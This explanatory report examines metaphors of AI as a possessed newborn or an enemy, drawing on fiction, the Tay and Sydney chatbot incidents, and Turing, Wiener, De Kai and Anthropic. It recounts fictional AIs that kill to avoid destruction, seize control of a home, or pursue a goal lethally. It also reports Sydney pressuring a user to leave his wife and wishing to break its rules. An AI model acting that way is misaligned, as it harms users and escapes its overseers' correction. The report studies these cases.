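# AI as a Possessed or Dangerous Newborn: the Stories, the People Who Tell Them, and Their Effect on Public Opinion

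## What the images are and how a metaphor works

People describe artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with things they know better, and some of the comparisons are dark. In one, AI is a newborn that has come out wrong, a monster's child or a baby possessed by a demon, and the adults decide they must send it back. In another, AI is the enemy in a war between people and machines that ends under a scorched sky, as in the film *The Matrix*.

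The difference matters because parents have duties even to a bad child, while nobody has a duty to raise an enemy. Other people will also ask the parents how the child turned out that way. Both images seem plausible partly because of how engineers make AI and the words they use for it.

### Machine learning in brief

A programmer writes the rules of a conventional program by hand. In machine learning, engineers build a program by adjusting its internal numbers to fit data. Most current systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of small calculating units. Engineers often call these units "neurons" because brains loosely inspired the design, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The strength of each connection between units is called a "weight", and training consists of adjusting the weights.

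A language model is a system that developers train to predict text. It starts with more or less random weights. The training software feeds in a passage with the next word held back, and the model calculates a probability for every word that might follow. If the right word gets 2 per cent, the software works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have raised that figure, moves the weight a tiny amount in that direction, and goes on to the next passage. This stage, called pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further to make the model useful, usually as an assistant. In one common method, people judge the model's answers, and the software uses numbers that shift the weights to "reward" the kind they prefer and "penalise"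 the kind they don't.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the classroom. Engineers speak of "teacher" and "student" models when they train one model on another's output. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich (2024), in *Hunting for AI metaphors*, counts "learning" among the field's root metaphors, which are so embedded in its language that speakers no longer notice them. It is also natural to say that developers grow a model rather than build it, because its abilities emerge in the weights during training and nobody writes them line by line.

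Researchers compared AI to a child early on. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of simulating an adult's, as Urbanomic's *After the Machine Child* recounts. The roboticist Hans Moravec later called intelligent machines "mind children". In Freethink's *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator*, the computer scientist De Kai contrasts the image of AI as a child with the image of AI as an enemy. He also argues that hand-coded logic has become a misleading picture of how AI works.

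Talk of spirits arises instead because developers cannot fully explain what they have made. They can look up every weight in a model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings as poorly understood and notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. People tend to imagine someone behind what they can't explain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews one explanation, from Justin Barrett's work on the origins of religion. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal, so evolution may have left humans too ready to detect someone behind an event. Fluent language adds to the effect, and Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind well-formed sentences, by analogy with seeing faces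 in clouds.

This habit seems especially easy to apply to a machine that talks and whose makers cannot say exactly why it gave a particular answer. *A Demon in a Box?*, an essay in The MIT Press Reader, illustrates the habit with a cabinet whose owners believed it was cursed even after the man behind the story revealed it was a hoax. The essay then asks readers to picture AI as another entity trapped in a box.

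The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distrusts the talk of mystery. She argues that developers infer "capabilities" from scores on finite tests, and that the puzzle may lie in what people read into a system that repeatedly outputs likely next words. Whether or not there is anything to explain, people who sense a mystery will look for someone behind it.

### Metaphors, frames and stories

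A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, so that people apply what they know about the second to the first. The best-known account is *Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff & Johnson, 2003), first published in 1980 by a linguist and a philosopher. It holds that metaphor is primarily a matter of thought and action, and only secondarily of words. For example, English speakers talk of attacking positions, defending claims and shooting down arguments, and they also argue that way, planning a strategy and treating the other person as an opponent.

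An entailment is a conclusion that people can draw from a metaphor. If time is money, then time is a limited resource, which makes it valuable and possible to waste. Speakers rarely spell these steps out, but they accept the conclusions when they accept the metaphor.

Every metaphor also leaves something out, which Lakoff and Johnson call highlighting and hiding. Their example is again the quarrel. Somebody who argues with you is giving you their time and may be trying to reach a mutual understanding, but you will probably lose sight of that if you think of the argument as a battle. Similarly, time is not really money, because you can't get back an afternoon you have wasted. Lakoff and Johnson regard this partial fit as unavoidable, since if a metaphor fitted completely, the two things would be the same.

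What people highlight or hide with a metaphor can matter a good deal in politics. When President Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s "the moral equivalent of war", the metaphor implied a foreign enemy and a duty to sacrifice, and cartoonists drew the enemy in Arab headdress. Amory Lovins described the same crisis as a choice between a "hard" and a "soft" energy path, which raised questions about kinds of fuel and involved no enemy. Lakoff and Johnson conclude that the truth of a metaphor usually matters less than the inferences people draw from it and the actions they feel entitled to take. Their evidence is mostly linguistic, so it is much better evidence of how English speakers talk than of how that talk affects them.

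They also identify a general metaphor, "creation is birth", behind phrases such as "the father of the hydrogen bomb". Calling AI a newborn therefore applies an old habit to a new invention. The phrase about the bomb led nobody to conclude that the bomb should be raised like a child, but people also describe AI with schoolroom vocabulary, which implies a childhood that other inventions lack.

Four neighbouring terms need separating from metaphor:

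- A **frame** is a way of presenting a subject that makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. De Vreese and Lecheler, in *Framing Theory*, caution that scholars have no single agreed definition. Robert Entman's version, which *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces, is handy because it lists what a frame promotes: a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A metaphor can supply all of these at once. If a chatbot insults a user, the child image suggests bad manners picked up from adults, and more careful teaching. The enemy image suggests hostility, and disarmament.
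- A **framing effect** is a change in people's judgement that the presentation causes. A frame may be everywhere and have no such effect.
- A **narrative** is a story with characters, causes and an outcome. "AI is a demon" is a metaphor, and it becomes a narrative once somebody summons the demon and comes to regret it.
- **Anthropomorphism** means attributing human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. Freire and colleagues distinguish it from animism, the attribution of life, soul or spirit, which need not be human in kind. The newborn image is plainly anthropomorphic. A demon in the machine belongs to both categories, since people imagine a spirit and then give it recognisable motives.

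### "AI is a newborn", feature by feature

The table compares five features of a newborn with their nearest counterparts in machine learning and shows how adding the word "possessed" affects what each feature implies.

| Feature | Nearest counterpart | If AI is a newborn | If the newborn is possessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | The end of training, or a model's release | Someone new has joined the family | Something has got in from outside |
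| Parents | Developers, or everyone whose writing is in the training data | They owe it care and answer for its conduct | They are its victims, or they invited it |
| Innocence | The random weights before training | Bad behaviour is a mistake, or an imitation of adults | Innocence is a disguise |
| Growth | More data, more computing power, later versions | Judgement will come with age | The intruder gets stronger |
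| Discipline | Feedback in post-training | Correction forms a good character | Correction teaches it to hide, and only expulsion works |

People who agree that AI is a child can still disagree about who belongs in the parents' row and so has to raise it. De Kai wants ordinary users to think of themselves as parents of AI. *Raising AI by lowering expectations*, a critical review of his book on the forum LessWrong, points to a passage in which he describes research scientists as inventing "more advanced species of newborns with artificial brains". On that description, the scientists look more like the parents, and users have little say over a system they did not design and cannot alter.

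The change in the row on innocence seems the most important, because it affects what people count as evidence. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary child will take polite, helpful answers as a sign that the upbringing is working. Someone who thinks of it as possessed can take the same answers as a sign of cunning, and bad answers as a sign of its true nature. If they hold that image firmly, it is hard to think of any chatbot output that would count against it.

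People also treat the possessed child and the monster's child as the same image, but they differ. A possessed child has another being inside it, and an exorcist drives that being out to save the child. This image allows for a good AI underneath. A monster's child is wrong all the way through, so there is nobody inside to rescue, and sending it back makes sense.

Both versions hide a good deal. A newborn has one body, while a company can run many copies of a model at once and charge for them. A company may also answer to shareholders, unlike a parent. The war image hides the makers even more, because it puts all humans on one side, including those who build the machines and those who buy them.

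### The images among their rivals

The newborn and the enemy are two of many images people use for AI. In 2023 Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. Most are sober, such as software, a tool, a black box, or a strategic asset. For each, Maas notes what it emphasizes to a policymaker.

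Maas lists "mind children" under relations, where it suggests parental duties and the idea that humanity may set a good or a bad example. He lists the demon under what AI is, next to "god-like AI", and it suggests a force beyond human understanding or control. The shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, is nearby and stands for inhumanity and deception. "Weapon" appears under uses. The possessed newborn belongs to two of these groups because it combines a claim about kinship with a claim about what AI is. Maas's list, which he calls non-exhaustive, has no entry for AI as an enemy in its own right. The nearest entries are the successor to humanity and the usurper of human decisions.

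Lawyers already have to choose among such comparisons. Maas reports that they have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat. These comparisons lead to very different conclusions about whether the laws of war permit the weapons. He declines to call any metaphor wrong and asks instead how well it suits a purpose. That is a little hard to reconcile with his warning that an analogy can imply characteristics that do not exist.

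Metaphors for AI also change quickly. Nerlich drew up a list of them in August 2024 with help from the chatbot Claude, and Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* compares it with a second list from 2025. The earlier list was full of oracles, wizards and crystal balls, along with assistants and Swiss army knives. The later one had funhouse mirrors, snake oil, fast food and a doomsday machine. She describes a shift from benefit to harm, from what AI does for one person to what it does to a society, and from the magical to the material. In later additions to the post, she sees signs of better-informed optimism.

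Comparing the 2024 and 2025 lists cannot quite establish that magical images of AI, including the demon, are fading. The 2024 list reflects public talk during a period of heavy marketing, while the 2025 list comes mainly from academic papers, so part of the change comes from who was speaking, as Nerlich partly acknowledges. Neither list counts how often people use a given image. The 2024 list does show that supernatural language need not be hostile, since people used "storytelling djinn" as praise. Nerlich also ranks metaphors by how human they make AI appear, from the calculator and the map up to the sorcerer, the golem and the overlord. The possessed newborn and the machine army would presumably rank near the top.

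### Four views and what divides them

People who take a position on these images broadly hold one of four views. Some accept that AI is a child and conclude that the task is to raise it well. Others defend the frightening images as fair warnings of catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to extinction. Some religious believers hold that spirits really do act through the machines, so they mean "possessed" literally. Critics of all three views say the images mislead the public, partly by drawing attention away from present harms, meaning the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, fraud, false information or lost work.

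No study of software will settle whether spirits exist, but evidence can help answer three questions behind much of the remaining disagreement. The first is whether the images fit machine learning, and in which respects. The second is how common they are in the news and in the minds of people who don't write about AI for a living. The third is whether the images change what people believe, or whether people pick the image that suits an opinion they already had.

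## The stories behind the images

People told stories about artificial beings long before neural networks existed. In most of these stories, the creature does harm or somebody fears it will, and the characters have to decide who is to blame. Their answer usually depends on where the creature came from, and it determines the remedy. For example, an owner can return a faulty product, but returning the creature would not help if it were a demon and would be cruel if it were a neglected child.

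### Makers and what they owe

In the earliest stories, artificial beings cause their makers no trouble. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the Royal Society's report on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, starts with Homer's *Iliad*, where the smith god Hephaestus has golden servants who think and speak. By the late Middle Ages the stories were darker. The scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste were rumoured to have made a bronze head that could answer any question, and the tales end with mishaps and the head's destruction, sometimes by a terrified layperson. The Royal Society takes the moral to be that mortals should not have such power. On that view, the maker is to blame for building such a thing at all, and the remedy is not to build it.

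The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that a holy man brings to life with sacred words. In one well-known version, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem to protect his community and animates it with a slip of paper bearing the name of God. He takes the slip out before each Sabbath, but one week he forgets, and the golem runs wild until he pulls the slip out. The danger in this version comes from a mistake in managing a strong servant, not from malice, and it can be prevented by remembering to switch the servant off.

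In an older tale from the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no reply, and tells him to return to his dust. The man has done no harm, but he fails a test of speech that any modern chatbot would pass.

The newborn in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is an eight-foot creature that a student, Victor Frankenstein, builds and brings to life. Victor runs out of the room because it looks hideous, and runs again when it comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand. The creature learns to speak and read by spying on a family in a cottage, and secretly gathers firewood for them. It begins to kill only after they see it and drive it away. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells Victor. It asks him for a companion. Victor agrees, but tears the unfinished companion apart because he fears the pair would have children.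 The creature kills his friend and his bride in revenge.

The creature blames Victor for deserting it and wants him to care for it. This is a killer's account of itself, and Victor, on his deathbed, does not find his own conduct blameworthy. But most later uses of the name Frankenstein leave out this dispute. The Royal Society treats the novel as the model for stories in which humanity's unnatural creations rise up, a fear that Isaac Asimov called the "Frankenstein complex". Keeping the revenge without the desertion also changes the remedy, because people respond to a rebellion with tighter control rather than the parental care the creature wanted.

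Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", seems to mark the shift from stories about a single abandoned, childlike creature to stories about an enemy army. A company mass-produces artificial workers, who rebel and kill almost everyone. The owners are at fault for wanting cheap labour, but the robots take revenge on far more people than the owners. The Royal Society sees the same plot in the *Terminator* films and the television series *Westworld*.

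### Babies the adults want to send back

The scene in which adults decide to send a bad baby back has no single known source, but changeling folklore comes closest to it. People in much of Europe told of fairies or trolls who stole a healthy baby and left one of their own in the cradle. The substitute screamed, ate without growing, or had an old face. In some tales the parents do something absurd, such as boiling water in eggshells, to trick it into exclaiming that it has never seen the like in all its centuries. In others they beat it or hold it near a fire so that its own kind will fetch it and return the stolen child.

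In these tales, the child suffers the remedy for what the fairies did. Folklorists including Susan Schoon Eberly have argued that many supposed changelings were sick or disabled children. Adults could be victims too. In Ireland in 1895, Michael Cleary burned his wife Bridget to death and maintained that she was a fairy substitute. People who believed the story could do terrible things while thinking they were rescuing someone.

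The changeling image doesn't fully fit AI. Parents who send a changeling back have somewhere to send it and expect a good child in exchange. A company can delete a model or return to an earlier version, but nobody is holding a healthy AI to swap for the bad one.

The evil-child films replaced the fairies with Satan and added human accomplices. In *Rosemary's Baby* (1968), an actor lets a coven of neighbours use his wife to bear the devil's son in return for success on the stage. They tell her the baby died. When she finds him alive, his eyes horrify her, but the coven's leader invites her to be a mother to him, and in the last scene she rocks the cradle. In *The Omen* (1976), a priest tells an American diplomat in Rome that his newborn son has died and persuades him to bring home another infant without telling his wife. The boy, Damien, is the Antichrist. The diplomat takes him to a church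 to kill him with consecrated daggers, but the police shoot the diplomat first.

The boys in *Rosemary's Baby* and *The Omen* are the devil's sons, so there is no innocent child inside for an exorcist to save. Neither boy chose his father, and most of the blame falls on adults who made a bargain or told a lie. Rosemary appears to accept her son, which viewers can see as love winning out or as the coven's final victory. Damien's adoptive father instead tries to kill him, and fails.

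In *Demon Seed* (1977), a computer takes the devil's place. The scientist Alex Harris builds Proteus IV, an AI that devises a treatment for leukaemia and refuses to help its owners mine the ocean floor. Harris denies it a terminal of its own, but he has left one connected at his house. Proteus uses it to take over the automated home, imprisons Harris's estranged wife Susan, and forces her to bear a child. Susan tries to destroy the child in its incubator, while Harris wants to save it. Under a metal shell they find what looks like the daughter they lost to leukaemia, who then speaks in the voice of Proteus. The AI is the monstrous parent and the newborn is partly human, which reverses the image people now apply to chatbots. Proteus bears most of the guilt, but Harris is responsible for leaving the terminal connected.

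An older legend involves a similar grief but has no villain. Cave and Dihal recount it in *Ancient dreams of intelligent machines*. After Descartes died in 1650, people began to say that he had ordered a walking, talking clockwork copy of his daughter Francine, who had died of scarlet fever at five. In the story, sailors on a voyage to Sweden opened the box where he kept the copy and threw her overboard just because she sat up.

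### The possessed doll and the faulty doll

Two versions of *Child's Play* share a basic plot but differ in the cause of the evil, which makes them easy to compare. In the 1988 film, police corner a serial killer in a toy shop, and he uses a voodoo chant to move his soul into a doll called Chucky. A mother buys the doll for her son Andy. She discovers the truth when she finds its batteries still in the box and realizes it has been talking without them. The manufacturer has done nothing wrong and no engineer could have repaired the doll, so the characters must kill the man inside it.

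In the 2019 remake of *Child's Play*, Chucky is an AI product that connects to the other devices in a home, rather than a possessed doll. A mistreated factory worker switches off the doll's safety limits after his supervisor fires him. A customer later returns the doll to a shop as defective, and Andy's mother, who works there, takes it home. Chucky wants to be Andy's best friend, and when he sees Andy and his friends laugh at a gory horror film, he concludes that they enjoy violence. The supervisor, the worker, the company and the children all contribute to the danger, and the remedies are the ordinary ones for a dangerous product, such as inspection and recall.

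In *M3GAN* (2022), Gemma, a toy designer, becomes the guardian of her orphaned niece Cady and has little idea how to comfort her. She builds a lifelike robot girl, tells it to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm, and lets it do much of the parenting while her employer hurries it to market. M3GAN follows the instruction by killing a neighbour's dog, then a bully, then the neighbour. The robot becomes dangerous because it has a broad goal and too little supervision, not because it is possessed or malicious from the start. Gemma and Cady eventually destroy it, but the damage began when Gemma handed it her own duty to care for Cady. She fails as a guardian before she fails as a maker, which has no equivalent in *Frankenstein*.

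### Who scorched the sky

In *The Matrix* (1999), the rebel leader Morpheus explains the war between people and machines to the newly freed hero, Neo. According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, he says that early in the twenty-first century humanity united in celebration as it "gave birth to AI". He does not know which side struck first, but he knows that "it was us that scorched the sky". The machines ran on solar power at the time, and people believed the machines could not survive without the sun. The machines turned to human bodies for energy instead and began growing people in fields.

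The blackened sky was therefore a human weapon, and it failed. Morpheus admits he has only scraps of information, but he is confessing to something his own side did and has no obvious reason to invent it. Later in the film, Agent Smith, a program that hunts the rebels, gives a different, self-serving account. He compares humanity to the dinosaurs and calls its replacement by machines evolution, which leaves nobody to blame.

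*The Second Renaissance*, a two-part short in the anthology *The Animatrix* (2003), tells the backstory, most of which is about makers rejecting their creation. People build robots that are content to serve them. In 2090 an owner threatens to destroy a robot called B1-66ER, which kills him and pleads at its trial that it did not want to die. The court rules against it. Governments then order the destruction of all robots, and the survivors found their own country, Zero One. It prospers, and human economies decline. When Zero One asks to join the United Nations, the human governments refuse, blockade it and finally attack it with nuclear weapons. The human leaders darken the sky only after the machines fight back and start to win.

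This is close to Victor's story on the scale of nations, including the request for acceptance and the refusal. The machines share the blame, because their representative signs the human surrender at the UN and then sets off a nuclear bomb in the building, and they go on to imprison the remaining humans. But viewers can point to several moments when people could have chosen differently, including a trial and the machines' application for UN membership.

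Retellings can easily omit who was responsible. In Filmsite's *Greatest Film Scenes*, the Earth "had been scorched as a result of a war", which is accurate but doesn't identify who scorched it. Someone who half remembers the film could well assume that the machines did, since they are its villains. It is not known how many people remember it that way.

Misremembering who burned the sky in *The Matrix* would reverse the story's lesson. People burn it in the film, a desperate measure that ruins the planet and leaves the machines in control. Someone who thinks the machines did it would see a story about a merciless enemy, which favours disarming AI or striking early, and could cite the film in support of the kind of drastic blow that fails in it. Both versions give people a reason to worry about AI, but only the accurate one also gives them a reason to worry about what frightened people might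 do.

### Tay and Sydney

Journalists and the public have applied these plots to real products. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. It was designed to learn from the people it talked to, and users goaded it into praising Hitler and abusing a game designer, partly through a feature that made it repeat what they typed. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and its head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Microsoft brought Tay back a week later and soon had to withdraw it again.

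Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, collected 1,000 tweets by different people about Tay's personality and actions, and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim. One wrote that it takes a village to raise a child, but that if the village is Twitter, the child turns out a vulgar racist. Others saw Tay as a threat and mentioned the Terminator or Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics and films. Neff and Nagy compare this threatening Tay to Frankenstein's monster. They read the tweets for themes and did not report how many fell under each, so their study shows that both stories circulated but not which was more common.

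Both reactions put little blame on Microsoft. People who saw a corrupted child mostly blamed the users, and one asked why the company should apologise when it had only held up a mirror. People who saw a monster mostly blamed technology in general. Neff and Nagy also quote some critics who were more specific and called it bad design to release such a bot on a platform notorious for harassment. Their criticism seems right, especially about the repeating feature, since repeating a slogan on command does not involve learning from users.

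Some evidence still supports the view that the people who interacted with Tay shaped its behaviour. Tay used technology from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million registered users in China, which by all accounts behaved much better. Neff and Nagy conclude that a bot's behaviour results from the interaction between the program and its users. The comparison with XiaoIce is suggestive, but the Chinese networks were also less public, which would have made organised pranks harder.

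The second case began in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper put the story on its front page, and Fortune (2023) wrote of the chatbot's "seeming dark side". Roose used the image of a troubled child, likening Sydney to a moody teenager trapped inside a second-rate search engine. He also remarked that in a science-fiction film, an engineer would already have pulled the plug.

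The transcript is less eerie when read in order. Early on, Roose asked the chatbot whether it would like to change any of its rules, and it said no. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden part of a person where the darkest traits lie, and encouraged the chatbot to speak from it and be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot first warned that "this is not the real me", then listed wishes that included breaking its rules, being free and being alive. It wrote a possession story after Roose had given it more or less the plot of one, a hidden being beneath a polite surface.

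Roose's prompting does not explain everything. The system began declaring its love about an hour into the conversation and continued when he tried to change the subject, even after he had asked for help buying a rake. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the system, said that it was not sentient, and guessed that it might have drawn on novels in which an AI seduces a human. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why it had happened.

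Microsoft treated Sydney as a fault in a product, like the Chucky of 2019, rather than as a child or a demon. The company reviewed the launch in *The new Bing & Edge*, and GeekWire quoted its explanation that very long sessions, of 15 or more questions, could confuse the model or let users provoke it into an unintended tone. Microsoft kept the product on the market. OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023) reports that the company limited users to five chats per session and 50 a day.

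### Sorting the hopes and fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. The table lists each pair, with example stories added for this report in the last column. The doll in the first row is not an AI.

| Hope | Matching fear | A story with both |
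|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *Child's Play* (1988): a killer escapes death and is stuck in a doll |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *R.U.R.*: robots do the work and people lose their purpose |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other | *M3GAN*: a robot comforts a child in her guardian's place |
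| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | The golem: a protector runs wild |

Control connects each hope to its fear. People want a servant that can act without constant instruction, but the same independence frightens them once they can no longer stop the servant. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society workshops, also found that control and its loss recur in films about AI.

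The scheme suits the war image well, since "uprising" describes it exactly. It suits the newborn less well because all four hopes concern what AI might do for people, which leaves no obvious place for what people might owe AI, or for the complaint of Frankenstein's creature. Fiction does deal with that question. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a few owners keep raising childlike digital beings for years after the company that sold them has closed. Nobody tries to destroy the world, and the difficulties are mostly money, tiredness and deciding when a digital being is old enough to make its own choices.

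Stories like Chiang's are rarer than stories about killers, and the Royal Society gives several reasons that have little to do with AI. Plots need conflict, and a perfect world is dull to read about. Films need bodies on the screen, so the machines look like people. Studios also prefer to repeat what has sold. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, has complained that studios approve films on the basis of past ones. The number of frightening stories is therefore poor evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

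The Royal Society worries that false fears could draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, or lead to bad regulation. But some participants in its own workshops, discussing nuclear power, thought that public fear had helped to build a culture of safety in that industry. These are expert judgements, and the workshops did not measure how stories affect audiences.

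They also concentrated on the English-speaking West. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a podgy robot cat who represents intelligent machines in Japan, where fiction more often presents them as friends or tools. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Mighty Atom, the friendly robot boy known in English as Astro Boy, has an origin similar to that of Shelley's creature. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son, rejects him because he cannot grow, and sells him to a circus. Another professor then raises him, giving him the care that Victor denied his creature. A Japanese director, Mahiro Maeda, also made *The Second Renaissance*, from a script by the Wachowskis.

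Research on stories from outside the English-speaking world was sparse for years. Cave and Dihal later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), which covers many more regions, including China, Africa and Latin America. The wider range matters here because stories from other traditions offer other remedies. In an old Chinese tale from the *Liezi*, a Daoist text, the craftsman Yan Shi presents King Mu with a figure that sings and dances. It winks at the king's concubines, and the furious king is about to have Yan Shi executed when Yan Shi takes the figure apart and shows him leather, wood, glue and paint. The king examines the pieces, finds that the figure cannot speak without its heart, and is delighted. He stops being afraid once he can see how the figure works. The makers of language models cannot yet show anyone how their systems work in this way.

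## The view that AI is a child to be raised

People who call AI a child usually mean that its behaviour comes from its upbringing. Developers train a model instead of writing its rules, so much depends on what people show it and what they reward. On this view, somebody is raising the system whether they mean to or not, and they should do it well. Those who hold the view disagree about who the parents are, and one of them now wants the AI to be the parent.

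### Turing's child and Wiener's pupil

Turing (1950) came to this idea as a way to save labour. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years, even if none of their work was discarded. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he proposed to program only a child's mind and teach it the rest.

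Turing guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the mechanism should be easy to program, and the teaching might take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. This process would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. Parents do not select among children this way, so even the original proposal was only partly about upbringing.

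Turing wanted to discipline the machine with punishment signals, which would make whatever had just happened less likely to recur, and reward signals, which would make it more likely. He added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also argued that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than their number allows. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give instructions in a symbolic language.

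Turing gives the teacher no duties to the pupil. His remark that other children would make fun of "the creature" at school is a joke about practicalities. He more seriously predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Developers of language models are in roughly that position today.

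A stronger reason for having a teacher came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he discussed machine translation. Linguists could not write rules that defined a good translation, and he doubted that they would soon. He therefore suggested having an expert translator criticise the machine's work and teach it "as a schoolteacher instructs human pupils". Later, the machine might need only an occasional refresher course. Developers who train language models on people's judgements rely on much the same argument, because nobody can write complete rules for a good answer either.

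Wiener did not think that teaching made machines safe. He warned in the same book that a machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if its own side dies out, unless the programmer has made survival part of the definition of victory. He had already argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines can act so fast that human criticism may have no effect until long after it is relevant. Teaching a machine therefore works only if the teacher can correct its mistakes before it acts on them.

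### Users as parents

De Kai, who also worked on machine translation, makes the case for parenthood most fully in his book *Raising AI* (2025). In the excerpt that Freethink published, he argues that machine learning has moved AI "from nature to nurture". Today's systems, he writes, "learn by copying their elders and peers". They also determine which posts, search results and videos people see, which in his view gives them more influence than most people have. He calls the usual picture of AI as machinery under our control "existentially perilous" and says instead that "AIs are our children." He then asks readers about their own parenting.

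Seeing AI as a child to be raised gives ordinary people something to do besides worry. The view also has some basis in fact, since developers train language models on text that millions of people wrote, and recommendation systems respond to what users click on.

A reviewer of the book objected that users don't have a parent's powers. Parents control a child's early surroundings and help to form its values before it goes out into the world, whereas users meet an AI system after the company has trained it. A user who deliberately likes varied posts will change what the system shows them but will hardly affect how it treats anyone else. The copying proves little, because children also copy siblings, classmates and neighbours. In the reviewer's version of the analogy, the engineers who train the system are the early parents, the companies that deploy it are the later ones, and users are the community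 around the child.

De Kai's best answer is that users can act together. He compares technology companies to schools and wants readers to form the equivalent of parent-teacher associations. Users do have more influence as a group, but they would exert it by cancelling subscriptions or lobbying for laws. They would be acting as customers and citizens, as they can with carmakers, rather than as parents. Microsoft's Tay is the best example of users shaping a system directly, but they could do so only while Microsoft allowed it. The reviewer seems to be mostly right, and if the metaphor applies to anybody, it applies to the developers.

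### Upbringing at Anthropic

At least one developer has taken up the role. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that describes the character it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of it. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish between giving a model clear rules and "cultivating good judgment and sound values". They generally prefer the second, and they try to explain the rules they set because they would like Claude to agree with those rules.

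One of their reasons, which would be familiar to many parents, is that they believe narrow training can affect general character. If a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person, the model may learn more generally that it is the kind of thing that puts protecting itself from blame ahead of the person it is talking to. Lawfare describes the document's aim as what Aristotle called *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to see what a particular situation requires. Aristotle thought people acquired this through experience and that the young generally lacked it.

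Parts of the constitution don't fit the comparison to a parent, though. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to experienced senior professionals when they explain why they trust its judgement. They also call it Anthropic's "production model" and describe it as central to the company's commercial success. And they ask Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical views, since training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. Parents overrule small children for similar reasons, but they expect to stop one day. Askell and Carlsmith tie this priority to the current period of AI development, which leaves open when it would end.

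Askell compares AI to a child more openly in interviews. She has likened her task to discovering that your six-year-old is a genius who will see through any bluff. On the podcast Offline with Jon Favreau, she described trying "to teach this child to be good" and wondered what such children would do at about 15, when they might be much smarter than the people who taught them. In a talk about the constitution, one of its authors suggested that it may work more as a guide to raising the model than as a law.

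In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses a question about surviving a "technological adolescence". The adolescent is humanity, which has to get through a dangerous age without destroying itself, so the text probably isn't evidence for the view that AI is a child to be raised. OpenAI calls its counterpart to Anthropic's constitution a "Model Spec", short for specification, an engineering term. The language of upbringing is therefore strong at one company, Anthropic, and stronger in what its staff say than in its constitution.

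A sceptic could regard all this as marketing, since a child is more appealing than a product. Askell and Carlsmith give a more practical reason for using words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Claude learned from human writing, so they expect its reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. This could justify using moral language in training even if Claude has no inner life.

### An AI mother

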